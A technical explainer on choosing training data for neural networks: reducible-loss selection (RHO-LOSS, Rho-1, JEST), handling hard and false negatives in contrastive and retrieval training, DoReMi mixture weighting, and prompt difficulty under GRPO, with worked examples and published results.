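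REDUCR trains a separate holdout model for each class, with extra weight on that class's examples. An example's score is a weighted average of its reducible losses under these models, with negative values set to zero. The weights in this average rise for classes where the network does badly, as in group DRO. Suppose an image from a rare class has a current loss of 3.0, a loss of 0.5 under its own class's holdout model, and a loss of 2.9 under another class's model. Its reducible losses are 2.5 and 0.1, so with equal weights its score is $0.5 \times 2.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 1.3$. If the rare class's weight rises to 0.9, the score rises to 2.26.

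Like separate loss thresholds, separate holdout models protect rare classes but not rare groups within a class. A holdout model for the waterbird class could still rely on the background.

Mindermann and colleagues say that RHO-LOSS could help or harm minority groups. A group that the network learns slowly keeps a high current loss, which raises its score, but a small group has little effect on the held-out loss. They suggest training the holdout model on unbiased data to indicate that every group matters. If the holdout data included enough gulls in forests, the holdout model's loss on the fourth image might fall from 2.9 to 0.5, and the image's score would then be 2.5, the highest of the four. *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (2024) applies the selection principle to fairness.

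### Do the savings survive at equal compute?

Counting training steps leaves out the computation used to choose examples. A forward pass takes about a third of the computation of a full training step on the same examples. Scoring ten times as many examples as the network trains on therefore takes as much computation as about 3.3 ordinary steps, which brings each RHO-LOSS step to about 4.3. RHO-LOSS reduced the number of passes by more than that factor on Clothing-1M, but only by factors of 1.7 on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 on CINIC-10. On those two datasets, it would have used more computation on a single machine than training in random order.

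Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, compared methods at equal computing time. They trained a BERT-like language model on one graphics processor for a fixed number of hours, then measured its average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. They counted the time spent scoring candidates but not the time spent training the holdout model or computing its losses, which many runs can share.

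| Training budget | Random order | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 77.1 | 75.7 |
| 12 hours | 77.8 | 76.5 |
| 24 hours | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| 12 hours, with free selection | 77.8 | 77.2 |

RHO-LOSS scored lower at every budget, though the gap at 24 hours is within the variation between runs. In the last row, both methods ran for the same number of training steps, which took RHO-LOSS about 5.3 times as long. Its validation loss was then slightly lower, at 2.19 against 2.21, but its GLUE score was still no better, so the time spent selecting examples was not the only problem on this task.

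Kaddour and colleagues also object to comparing how soon each method reaches a target accuracy. Networks usually perform best after the learning rate has fallen close to zero, which normally happens at the end of a planned run. A baseline planned for 100 passes through the data may look poor after 20, even if a run planned for 20 would have done much better. A fair comparison therefore requires setting the training budget first and planning each run to end when that budget is used up.

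One reply is that selection is easy to do in parallel. Adding machines to ordinary training eventually stops making it faster, but extra machines can score the next candidates while the main ones train. This can shorten the wait, but it doesn't reduce total computation. Mindermann and colleagues also report that on Clothing-1M, RHO-LOSS reached the peak accuracy of random-order training with 2.7 times less computation, even counting the computation used to train the holdout model.

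Another reply is to let a small model select the examples. In the workshop version, a small network chose its own training examples by reducible loss, and a larger network with a different architecture then trained on the same sequence without scoring any candidates. Other developers could reuse the saved sequence.

The gains probably depend on the data. Clothing-1M has many wrong labels and near-duplicates, so many of its examples can be skipped. Kaddour and colleagues trained on less than one pass of web text, so the network rarely trained on the same passage twice. They also selected whole sequences of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), which can mix useful and useless material.

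### Choosing individual tokens

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) apply a similar rule to single tokens. They continued training a small language model on mathematical web pages and found that the loss dropped clearly for only 26% of tokens. It was already low for 51%, stayed high for 11%, and rose for 12%.

Their method trains a reference model on a small set of high-quality text. The main model then processes each page in full but trains only on the 60% or 70% of tokens with the largest excess loss, meaning its own loss minus the reference model's. A username in a forum post is hard for both models to predict, so its excess loss is low. The next step of a calculation may be hard for the main model but easy for the reference model, which makes its excess loss high. Selection adds almost no computation during training, because the main model computes every token's loss anyway and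 the reference losses can be computed and stored in advance.

After 15 billion tokens of mathematical text, selection raised average accuracy on nine sets of math problems from 21.6% to 38.1% for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and from 55.8% to 66.2% for one with 7 billion. On 80 billion tokens of general text and code, it raised the average over 15 benchmarks by 6.8 points.

Much of the gain on math may come from the reference data, half a billion tokens of curated and synthetic math text that the comparison model didn't train on. When Lin, Gou and colleagues trained the reference model on the same web pages as the main model, the average gain on six of the nine sets was much smaller. It was 2.4 points when they scored tokens by the reference model's loss, 1.5 when they used its uncertainty, and 3.3 when they combined the two. None of these scores uses the main model's loss, so the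 comparison doesn't isolate how much the curated text contributes. *ssToken* (2025) describes the improvements from reference models as substantial but calls for more practical and flexible ways to select tokens.

### Choosing whole batches

*Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* (Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2024) extends the rule to models that match images with captions. These models learn to tell an image's own caption from the other captions in the batch, so the value of an example depends on the rest of the batch. A model learns more from a photo of a terrier when the batch also has a caption about a spaniel than when it has one about a truck.

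JEST scores a batch by its loss under the current model minus its loss under a reference model. It builds the batch in 16 parts, choosing each part by how much the current model could learn from it given the examples already selected. At its strictest setting, JEST picks 32,768 image-caption pairs from 327,680. A model trained this way on 0.67 billion pairs matched one trained on 3 billion randomly chosen pairs. Choosing batches by current loss alone gave smaller gains, which declined sooner as the selection became stricter.

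JEST also addresses the compute objection more directly. With full-resolution scoring, each step takes 2.3 times as much compute as an ordinary one, even with stored reference losses. A more efficient version scores images at low resolution and trains on half of the selected images at low resolution, which reduces this to 1.1 times.

| Method | Pairs used in training | Total computation | Average accuracy compared with SigLIP |
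|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, random order | 40 billion | 100% | – |
| JEST, full resolution | 4 billion | 23% | +2.8 points |
| JEST, low-resolution scoring | 4 billion | 11% | +0.9 points |

The totals equal the number of pairs times the compute per step, so they appear to leave out the compute used to train the reference model. Several training runs could share one reference model, but a developer who trains only one model would have to add all of that compute to the total for a single run.

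As with Rho-1, the choice of reference data mattered a lot. A reference model trained on 100 million carefully filtered pairs improved JEST's results by 2.7%, while one trained on a billion loosely filtered pairs improved them by only 0.3%, even though it was the better model on its own. Evans and colleagues call this dependence on a small, well-curated set the method's main limitation, because the set determines which data the model learns from. A kind of image that the curators left out could have the same problem as the gull in the forest.

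### Doing without a separate holdout model

In reinforcement learning, an agent stores its past experiences and repeatedly trains on samples from them. A common method, prioritized experience replay, favors experiences where the agent's prediction of future reward was most wrong. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (Sujit, Nath and colleagues, 2022) instead prioritizes them by the agent's loss minus the loss of its target network, an older copy of the agent's network that many algorithms already keep. This requires only one extra forward pass.

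A 7-by-7 grid with a reward of 2 in one corner and a random reward between −0.5 and 0.5 near the center illustrates the difference. The random reward is unpredictable, so its error stays high. Prioritized replay kept sampling it and, with limited experience, failed to learn the way to the corner. Prioritizing by reducible loss avoided this problem. It also beat both ordinary and prioritized replay on six of nine simulated robot tasks.

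The older copy is a weak substitute for a holdout model because it learned from the same experiences. If neither network has learned a rare but predictable event, both losses are high, so the event gets a low priority. New experiences start with the highest priority, which gives the agent some chance to learn from them before their priority drops.

*Prediction-Oriented Subsampling from Data Streams* (2025) shows that one of its selection objectives is a special case of RHO-LOSS in which the holdout set is the candidate example itself. The second loss then comes from the main model after it has been updated on that example.

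*Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores each training example by how much the model's loss on it falls when the three most similar held-out examples are added to the prompt. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 0.4, the score is 1.6. This is closer to the original derivation than using a fixed holdout model, because the second loss reflects both the held-out examples and what the main model has learned so far. In the main experiments, however, Zhang and colleagues computed the scores only once, before training.

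Zhang and colleagues used the scores as loss weights and asked GPT-4o which of two trained models gave answers closer to the desired ones. Their method won 61% to 94% of comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the model and data, and 46% to 57% of comparisons with weights based on RHO-LOSS. It added about 1.5% to the training time, compared with 10% for RHO-LOSS. They trained each model only once, so small differences between their method and RHO-LOSS are weak evidence that one is better. They warn that if the held-out examples are noisy or unrepresentative, a model can match them well and still do worse on new data.

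## When is a hard negative really a match?

JEST trains image-caption models by contrastive learning, in which a network learns which items belong together. Developers also use contrastive learning for face recognition, for search engines and for learning image features without labels. Each training step uses an anchor (in search, the query), a positive that matches it, and several negatives that are assumed not to. A hard negative is one that the network scores as similar to the anchor. The network learns the most from hard negatives, but they are also the most likely to be unlabeled matches.

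### The weighting built into the loss

The network turns each item into a list of numbers of total length one, its embedding. The similarity of two items is the dot product of their embeddings, which ranges from −1 to 1. If the positive has similarity $s_+$ and the $N$ negatives have similarities $s_1, \dots, s_N$, the usual loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_+/t}}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{s_+/t} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s_i/t}.$$

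This is the cross-entropy for picking the positive out of $N+1$ candidates. The temperature $t$ is a setting that controls how sharply the loss separates similar scores. Since $L = -s_+/t + \log Z$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = \frac{1}{t}\cdot\frac{e^{s_i/t}}{Z}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_+} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}.$$

All the negatives share the same $Z$, so each one's weight is proportional to $e^{s_i/t}$. At a temperature of 0.1, a negative with similarity 0.8 gets $e^{3}$, or about 20, times the weight of one with similarity 0.5. At a temperature of 0.5, it gets only 1.8 times the weight. The loss therefore upweights hard negatives even if the developer samples them at random.

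A contrastive loss that upweights hard negatives also upweights false negatives, which are unlabeled matches. If 10% of the negatives really match the anchor and have a similarity of 0.8, while the rest have 0.5, the false negatives receive 69% of the total push away from the anchor at a temperature of 0.1. *Trading Hard Negatives and True Negatives* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the same dilemma in recommender systems. A film that a user hasn't watched counts as a negative, but the user may never have come across it. Hard and false negatives both have high scores, and there is often no other information to tell them apart.

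### Why FaceNet avoids the hardest negatives

Face recognition has identity labels, so most of its negatives are real, yet the hardest ones still cause trouble. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network on triplets, each with an anchor face, another photo of the same person and a photo of someone else. If $d_p$ is the squared distance between the embeddings of the anchor and the positive, and $d_n$ the squared distance between the anchor and the negative, the loss is

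$$\max(0,\; d_p - d_n + \alpha).$$

The margin $\alpha$, set to 0.2, is how much farther the negative has to be from the anchor than the positive is. Most random triplets already satisfy the margin and have a loss of zero, so the network learns nothing from them.

Schroff and colleagues searched for hard negatives, those closest to each anchor, within minibatches of about 1,800 faces. Searching all 100 to 200 million training images would take too long, and they also warn that mislabeled and badly photographed faces would dominate the result. Even within minibatches, choosing the hardest negatives early in training could make the network collapse and give every face the same embedding.

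The loss formula suggests why. A collapsed network has $d_p = d_n = 0$, so every triplet has a loss of 0.2. The table compares this with the losses of three triplets in which the matching face is at a squared distance of 0.5.

| Negative | Squared distance $d_n$ | Loss | Loss after collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Semi-hard | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |

Collapsing lowers the loss on the hard triplet but raises it on the other two triplets. Schroff and colleagues therefore chose semi-hard negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive is but still within the margin. This also helps with wrong labels, because a photo of the anchor's own face labeled with another name is likely to be closer to the anchor than the positive is, and in that case semi-hard selection excludes it.

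### Correcting for an assumed share of false negatives

Without labels, a developer has to make the positives. SimCLR, a standard method for images, creates two altered copies of each photo by cropping it and changing its colors. The two copies are each other's positives, and the other photos in the batch are negatives. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, about a tenth of the negatives will show the same kind of object as the anchor. When Chuang, Robinson and colleagues used labels to remove such negatives in *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (2020), the learned features became more accurate. Their debiased loss is designed to get some of this benefit without labels.

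Let $\tau$ be the share of the data that belongs to the anchor's class. A random item comes from the distribution

$$p = \tau\, p^+ + (1-\tau)\, p^-,$$

where $p^+$ covers items of the same class and $p^-$ covers all others. Rearranging gives the distribution of true negatives, which nobody can sample directly, in terms of two that can be sampled:

$$p^- = \frac{p - \tau\, p^+}{1-\tau}.$$

The same relation holds for averages. If $A$ is the average of $e^{s/t}$ over random items and $A^+$ is its average over positives, the average over true negatives is

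$$A^- = \frac{A - \tau A^+}{1-\tau}.$$

The debiased loss replaces the sum over negatives with $N A^-$. With small samples, the estimate of $A^-$ can be negative, which would make the logarithm undefined, so Chuang and colleagues clip the estimate from below at $e^{-1/t}$, the lowest value the true $A^-$ can take.

For example, suppose the temperature is 0.5, $\tau = 0.1$, and items of the anchor's class have a similarity of 0.8 to it, while all others have 0.2. Then $A^+ = e^{1.6} \approx 4.95$, the true negatives average $e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$, and $A$ is about 1.84. The formula gives $(1.84 - 0.495)/0.9 \approx 1.49$, which matches the true negatives' average. In practice, though, the positives are altered copies of the anchor, which tend to resemble it more than other photos of the same class do. If their similarity were 0.95, the estimate would be 1.30, which is too low.

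The correction also applies only to the total, so the loss still pushes every false negative away. It compensates by pulling the anchor harder toward its known positives.

On STL10, a set of mostly unlabeled photographs, this small change raised SimCLR's accuracy by 4.26 points. (Accuracy here and below is that of a linear classifier trained on the fixed features.) The gain was only about 1 point on a dataset with 100 classes, where a random negative is rarely a false one. The theory assumes all classes are about equally common. *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) points out that the loss uses the same share of false negatives for every anchor, although an anchor from a common class has many more than one from a rare class.

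### Sampling negatives by similarity

Debiasing leaves the choice of negatives random. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, combine it with a preference for hard ones. They draw negatives from a distribution that multiplies each item's usual probability by an exponential of its similarity to the anchor:

$$q_\beta(x) \propto e^{\beta s(x)/t}\, p(x)$$

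The concentration parameter $\beta$ sets how strong the preference is, and $\beta = 0$ gives the debiased loss. The method reweights the negatives already in the batch, which takes two extra lines of code. The loss already contains a factor $e^{s/t}$ for a negative with similarity $s$ at temperature $t$, so the added weight makes each negative's contribution proportional to $e^{(\beta+1)s/t}$. At a temperature of 0.5 and $\beta = 1$, a negative with similarity 0.8 counts 3.3 times as much as one with similarity 0.5, compared with 1.8 times when $\beta = 0$.

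Robinson and colleagues remove the false negatives by subtracting a similarity-weighted average over positives, as in the debiased loss. They keep $\tau$ at its value for random items, even though weighting by similarity raises the share of false negatives. In the example with similarities of 0.8 and 0.2, $\beta = 1$ raises this share from 10% to 27%, so the correction is too small.

On STL10, similarity weighting alone and debiasing alone gave about the same accuracy, both better than SimCLR, and combining them worked best. With 510 negatives per anchor, the combination was 7.3 points more accurate than SimCLR and 3.2 points more accurate than the best debiased run. It also reached SimCLR's final accuracy after 60 passes through the data instead of 400. The gains on CIFAR-100 were smaller, at 3.0 and 1.9 points. On CIFAR-10, the gain was slight and disappeared as the number of negatives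 grew.

Accuracy eventually fell as $\beta$ rose, except when Robinson and colleagues used labels to supply real same-class positives. With those positives, accuracy rose and then leveled off. They used the labels only to estimate how much to subtract, not to choose the negatives. This is good evidence that false negatives, rather than hardness itself, limit how hard the negatives can usefully be.

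### Mining negatives for search

In a search engine, the anchor is a query and the candidates are millions of passages. A dense retriever embeds every passage in advance, so to answer a query it only has to embed the query and find the closest passages. During training, the negatives for one query are usually the positives of the other queries in the batch. These negatives are nearly always far too easy. If 100 of 8.8 million passages are hard for a query, 127 random negatives will include one of them about once in 700 batches.

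Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, found that random negatives never overlapped with the 100 passages that the trained retriever scored highest, and that their gradients were close to zero. Their method, ANCE, finds negatives with the retriever itself:

1. Train the retriever on negatives from BM25, a standard keyword search.
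2. Embed the whole collection with the current network and build a search index.
3. For each query, retrieve the top 200 passages, leave out the labeled positives, and use one of the others, chosen at random, as the negative.
4. While training continues, let a second group of processors embed the collection again with a newer copy of the network, and replace the index every 10,000 batches.

The fourth step takes up most of the running time, since embedding a large collection of web documents takes ten hours on one processor. The table shows results on MS MARCO, a set of real Bing queries. The measure is mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of the queries' scores. A query scores 1 if the first correct passage is at the top of the results, 1/2 if it is second and so on, and zero if it is not in the top ten.

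| Source of negatives | MRR |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.261 |
| Hardest in the batch | 0.256 |
| BM25 | 0.299 |
| BM25 and random, equally mixed | 0.311 |
| ANCE | 0.330 |

Picking the hardest negatives in a batch didn't help, presumably because the batch contains no hard ones. Switching an existing retriever in a commercial search engine to ANCE improved its results by 14% to 18%.

### Filtering out likely matches

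MS MARCO has an average of 1.1 labeled positives per query. Annotators looked at only a few passages for each query, so many correct answers among the 8.8 million passages have no label. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) manually checked the top-ranked unlabeled passages for 100 queries and found that about 70% were correct or highly relevant. For the query "How many kilohertz in a megahertz", the second-ranked passage explained that 0.005 megahertz is 5 kilohertz, yet it counted as a negative.

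Qu and colleagues addressed this with a cross-encoder, a network that takes the query and a passage together as input. This is more accurate than comparing separate embeddings but much too slow to run on every passage, so they ran it only on top-ranked passages and kept as negatives those it scored below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Negatives in training | MRR on MS MARCO |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.333 |
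| With hard negatives, unfiltered | 0.260 |
| With hard negatives, filtered | 0.364 |

Qu and colleagues' retriever performed much worse when trained with unfiltered hard negatives than with random ones, which seems to contradict ANCE. *Condenser* (2021) also reports that unfiltered hard negatives helped, and suggests that its retriever had found better ones. Qu and colleagues also started from a much stronger baseline than the 0.261 in the ANCE experiments, because they shared passages between processors, which gave each query up to 4,095 random negatives. ANCE draws evenly from the top 200 passages, while Qu and colleagues' filter removed more passages near the top of the ranking than further down. The harm from unfiltered mining probably depends on how far down the ranking the negatives come from.

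Several methods try to avoid training on false negatives. SimANS, which the survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes, samples negatives ranked close to the known positive, neither too hard nor too easy, much like FaceNet's semi-hard negatives. NV-Retriever (2024) drops any candidate that scores above 95% of the known positive's score. The cutoff is 0.76 for a query whose positive scores 0.80, and 0.475 for one whose positive scores 0.50. A relative cutoff adapts to queries whose scores are all high or all low, but it still drops real negatives that score above it and keeps false negatives that score below it.

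Filtering doesn't always make hard negatives worthwhile. In *WebFAQ 2.0*, Dinzinger, Topi and colleagues (2026) mined them for 1.25 million questions in 20 languages. Training on the four candidates that a cross-encoder ranked highest gave worse results overall than training on random negatives. On English questions from one benchmark, the score fell from 37.2 to 23.8. Filtering recovered some of the loss, but random negatives remained the safer choice. The filter's design may partly explain this. Dinzinger and colleagues say it follows RocketQA, but it discards passages with scores below 0.1 as well as those above 0.9. That leaves passages with ambiguous scores, whereas in RocketQA, Qu and colleagues kept only the clear negatives.

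### Relabeling with language models

A false negative is also a positive missing from the training data, so discarding it wastes information. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for false negatives in a widely used collection of 1.6 million training pairs from 15 data sets. They measured results on BEIR, a group of search benchmarks, using nDCG@10. This metric scores the top ten results from 0 to 1, where one point is 0.01, and gives more credit for relevant passages near the top.

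Before correcting any labels, they trained retrievers, leaving out one data set at a time. Removing 8 of the 15 data sets cut the training pairs to 680,000 and raised the score by 1.0 point, from 0.519 to 0.529. They used BEIR results to decide which data sets to remove, so some of this gain may not carry over to other benchmarks.

For the remaining seven data sets, they used two language models as judges. GPT-4o mini compared each query's hard negatives with its known positives and flagged any that seemed relevant. The more expensive GPT-4o then rechecked the flagged queries. It confirmed at least one false negative for 326,301 of the 485,823 MS MARCO queries, or 67% (reported as 56% in the paper's text), but for only 3% of queries in a data set about scientific papers.

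Thakur and colleagues then compared three ways to use these judgments, and relabeling the false negatives as positives worked best. It added 0.7 points for E5, a retriever with 110 million parameters, and 1.4 points for a retriever based on the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5. On benchmarks from domains not covered in training, E5 gained 2.0 points and the Qwen model gained 1.3.

The judges are far from perfect. On 670 pairs that people also labeled, GPT-4o's agreement with them was 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a query about which of two named magazines covers food, the judges relabeled *Food & Wine* as a positive, although it was neither of the two. In other cases they exposed errors in the original labels. One passage labeled positive implied that the top ice hockey league began in 1997, while one labeled negative gave the correct year, 1917.

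Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, ask a more specific question than whether a passage is relevant, namely whether it contains an answer. Their method uses an open-source model, Qwen3-32B, in two stages:

1. For the known positive and up to ten hard negatives, the model copies out the words that answer the query, or reports that there are none.
2. The model ranks these snippets by how directly and correctly they answer the query.

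If a negative's snippet ranks above the positive's, the negative becomes a positive. If it ranks lower, the negative is dropped as ambiguous. A passage with no answer stays a negative. Ranking snippets gave a higher BEIR score than ranking whole passages (0.521 vs. 0.516), perhaps because passages on the same topic share so much background text.

The quality of the labeling model is critical. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, the score fell to 0.501, below the 0.508 obtained with the original data. The smaller model relabeled 31% of negatives as positives, compared with 16% for the larger one, and it agreed less often with human judges.

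### Discard, relabel or soften?

Both papers report results for E5 trained on the same seven data sets, so their scores can be compared. Each score is an average over 16 BEIR benchmarks.

| What happens to suspected false negatives | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Stay as negatives | 0.508 |
| Whole training example dropped (Thakur and colleagues) | 0.506 |
| Dropped by NV-Retriever's score cutoff (Choi and colleagues) | 0.511 |
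| Dropped after GPT-4o's judgment (Thakur and colleagues) | 0.511 |
| Relabeled as positives (Thakur and colleagues) | 0.515 |
| Relabeled or dropped, depending on rank (Choi and colleagues) | 0.521 |

Dropping every example with a false negative removed about half of the training data but lowered the score by only 0.2 points. Dropping just the false negatives raised the score by 0.3 points with E5 and lowered it by 0.2 with the Qwen model. Relabeling them as positives gained more with both models. Dropping a false negative only stops training from pushing the query away from a relevant passage. Relabeling also pulls the query toward that passage, which matters when most queries have a single positive.

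The last row may reflect a copying error. All 16 E5 scores that Choi and colleagues report for relabeling alone are identical to those Thakur and colleagues published for dropping the negatives that GPT-4o mini had flagged. Six of the 16 scores behind the 0.521 also match another column of Thakur and colleagues' table. With a second, larger retriever, the combined method raised the average from 0.546 to 0.554, and relabeling alone reached 0.551, so the improvement seems real even if its size with E5 is uncertain.

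Softening avoids a yes-or-no decision. One version, MarginMSE, trains the retriever to reproduce the gap between a cross-encoder's scores for the positive and each negative. If the cross-encoder scores the positive 9.0 and a suspicious negative 8.8, the retriever learns to place them 0.2 apart. An unrelated passage that scores 1.0 should end up 8.0 below the positive. Dinzinger and colleagues found that MarginMSE worked much better with their hard negatives than contrastive training did. It gave the best results in most languages other than English, but in English it did worse than training with random negatives.

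Another version adds uncertainty to the target of the contrastive loss. *I-Con* (2025) proposes this because the debiased loss, it argues, subtracts terms inside the softmax, so its outputs are no longer real probabilities. If the target gives candidate $i$ a probability $y_i$ and the network gives it $P_i$, the gradient on its similarity is $(P_i - y_i)/t$. An ordinary negative has $y_i = 0$, so the loss keeps pushing it away however small $P_i$ gets. With $y_i = 0.05$, the push stops when $P_i$ falls to 0.05, and below that the loss pulls the candidate back.

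None of these experiments compares softening with relabeling on the same data. Soft scores also carry over the mistakes of the ranker that produced them, and rankers are often trained on the same incomplete labels. On two of the data sets, the best of six existing rankers identified only 53% and 64% of the false negatives that GPT-4o found. When Thakur and colleagues trained a ranker on the relabeled data, its BEIR score rose from 0.575 to 0.583.

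## Does focusing on hard prompts help language models?

Developers can emphasize difficult material at two stages of a language model's training. In pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, they choose how much to take from each source, such as books, code or web pages. Later, when the model practices solving problems, they choose which prompts it gets. Researchers have tried group DRO at both stages. Emphasizing difficulty is better supported at the second stage, but mainly for prompts that the model can learn to solve during training.

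### Group DRO over sources of text

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to set the proportions of the pretraining data, with each source as a group. Weighting sources by their loss would favor the least predictable text, so DoReMi uses the excess loss over a reference model, as Rho-1 does for single tokens:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, with group DRO. A source gains weight when the proxy's excess loss on it is high.
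3. Average the weights over the proxy's whole training run.
4. Set both small models aside and train a large one on text sampled in these proportions.

On The Pile, a collection of 22 sources, this raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61% and cut scientific papers from ArXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. A model with 8 billion parameters then scored 6.5 points higher on average over five language tasks than one trained on the default mixture, and it matched that model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one. The large model's loss was lower than with the default mixture on all 22 sources, including the 13 whose share had shrunk. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples from both the most and the least predictable sources, so cutting them does little harm.

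Weighting sources by difficulty alone produced smaller gains. Xie and colleagues tried using only the proxy's loss, which favors the hardest sources, and only the reference model's loss, which favors the easiest. At one billion parameters, the proxy, which was trained with group DRO, did worse than ordinary training on all 22 sources, but a new model trained on data resampled according to the proxy's averaged source weights did better on 19. Xie and colleagues suspect that the proxy did worse because its training weighted the loss instead of resampling the data.

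### Did DoReMi's gains hold up?

Later comparisons were less favorable to DoReMi. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources. DoReMi beat equal proportions on three of them. On a combination of web pages, code and Wikipedia, it reached a perplexity of 48.5, compared with 41.6 for equal proportions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. DoReMi's update considers only how training on a source affects the loss on that source, although it can also reduce the loss on others. The comparison is a little unfair to DoReMi because the test measured average loss, while DoReMi minimizes the worst excess loss.

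*Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (Held, Paranjape and colleagues, 2025) compared nine data mixtures, including three versions of DoReMi, on models with up to 4.1 billion parameters. UniMax performed best. It is a simple rule that spreads training as evenly as possible over the data sources but caps how often any of them repeats.

DoReMi's weights also depend on how long the proxy trains. In *Chameleon* (2025), ArXiv's weight was 25.1% after 1,000 steps and 5.7% after 10,000. In *HERMES* (2026), replacing equal weights with DoReMi's lowered average accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points in three of four comparisons and made no difference in the fourth. Some of these drops are within the noise.

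*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, used by the developers of the Olmo 3 language models. They train many tiny models on different mixtures of text, fit a formula that predicts task performance from the proportions, and choose the mixture with the best prediction. For 24 topics, the default is 75 models with 30 million parameters each. In a test with 64 sources, mixtures chosen this way improved performance on downstream tasks by about 12% over sampling each source in proportion to its size. Because this approach measures which text helps, it doesn't need to use difficulty as a proxy for usefulness.

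### When does a prompt give a learning signal?

After pretraining, developers often train a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with a known result. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), where "group" means several answers to the same prompt and not a subset of the data. The model writes $G$ answers, and each gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer:

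$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

$$U(p) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

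If a model solves a prompt 5% of the time, all eight answers are wrong with probability $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$, which leaves a 34% chance that the group contains both right and wrong answers. *ThinkPrior* (2026) uses this probability to choose prompts.

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group of eight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 95% | 34% |

When a model trains on labeled examples, a confident error produces a large gradient. Under GRPO, however, a prompt that the model never solves is as useless for training as one it always solves. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the expected gradient is largest when the model solves a prompt 50% of the time.

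GRPO upweights rare successes within a group. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is about 2.5, compared with 0.9 for each correct answer when four are correct. The extra weight helps if the rare correct answer came from good reasoning, but not if it was a lucky guess.

### Training on the hardest tenth

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, asked which prompts to choose if a developer can use only 10% of a pool. Before training, they measured each prompt's difficulty by having the model answer it several times and recording the share of correct answers. They used five answers per prompt for GSM8K, a set of 7,473 grade-school math problems, and ten for a task of tracking objects through a series of swaps. They then trained separately on the hardest tenth, the easiest tenth, a tenth from around the median and a random tenth, with the same number of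 steps each time. The table shows the gain in test accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Easiest | Middle | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K | Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Object tracking | Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Object tracking | Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
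| Object tracking | Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

Training on the hardest prompts gave the best results every time, but on GSM8K it beat training on random prompts by only 1 to 5 points, so most of the benefit came from avoiding easy prompts. The lead was larger on object tracking, but that pool has only 125 training problems, so each subset contained about 12.

Pikus and colleagues attribute the results to the share of training steps with a mixed group. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, that share was 34% for the hardest prompts, 25% for the middle ones, 19% for random ones and 4% for the easiest. Across all models and subsets, it explained about two-thirds of the variation in gains.

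Some of the other claims are weaker. The abstract reports gains of up to 47%, but the largest in the paper's tables is 40.3 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. Only the hardest subset improved Qwen3-4B's score on a much more difficult math competition, but the gain was one question out of 15. Qwen3-14B gained 39.4 points on grade-school math, so it began at no more than about 61%, which is low for such a model. Part of its improvement may have come from learning to write answers in the form that the checker accepts.

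### Why do other studies favor medium prompts?

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It trained two math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on prompts sorted by how often the starting model answered them correctly in eight tries. Medium prompts helped most, easy prompts gave smaller but steady gains, and hard prompts, which the starting model had failed all eight times, helped least. Training on easy and medium prompts together worked better than training on the full data set.

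A second experiment in the same paper helps reconcile the two results. It started with prompts that the model solved at least once in two tries, then added those it solved at least once in four or in eight. Performance improved almost every time, so harder prompts helped as long as the model sometimes solved them.

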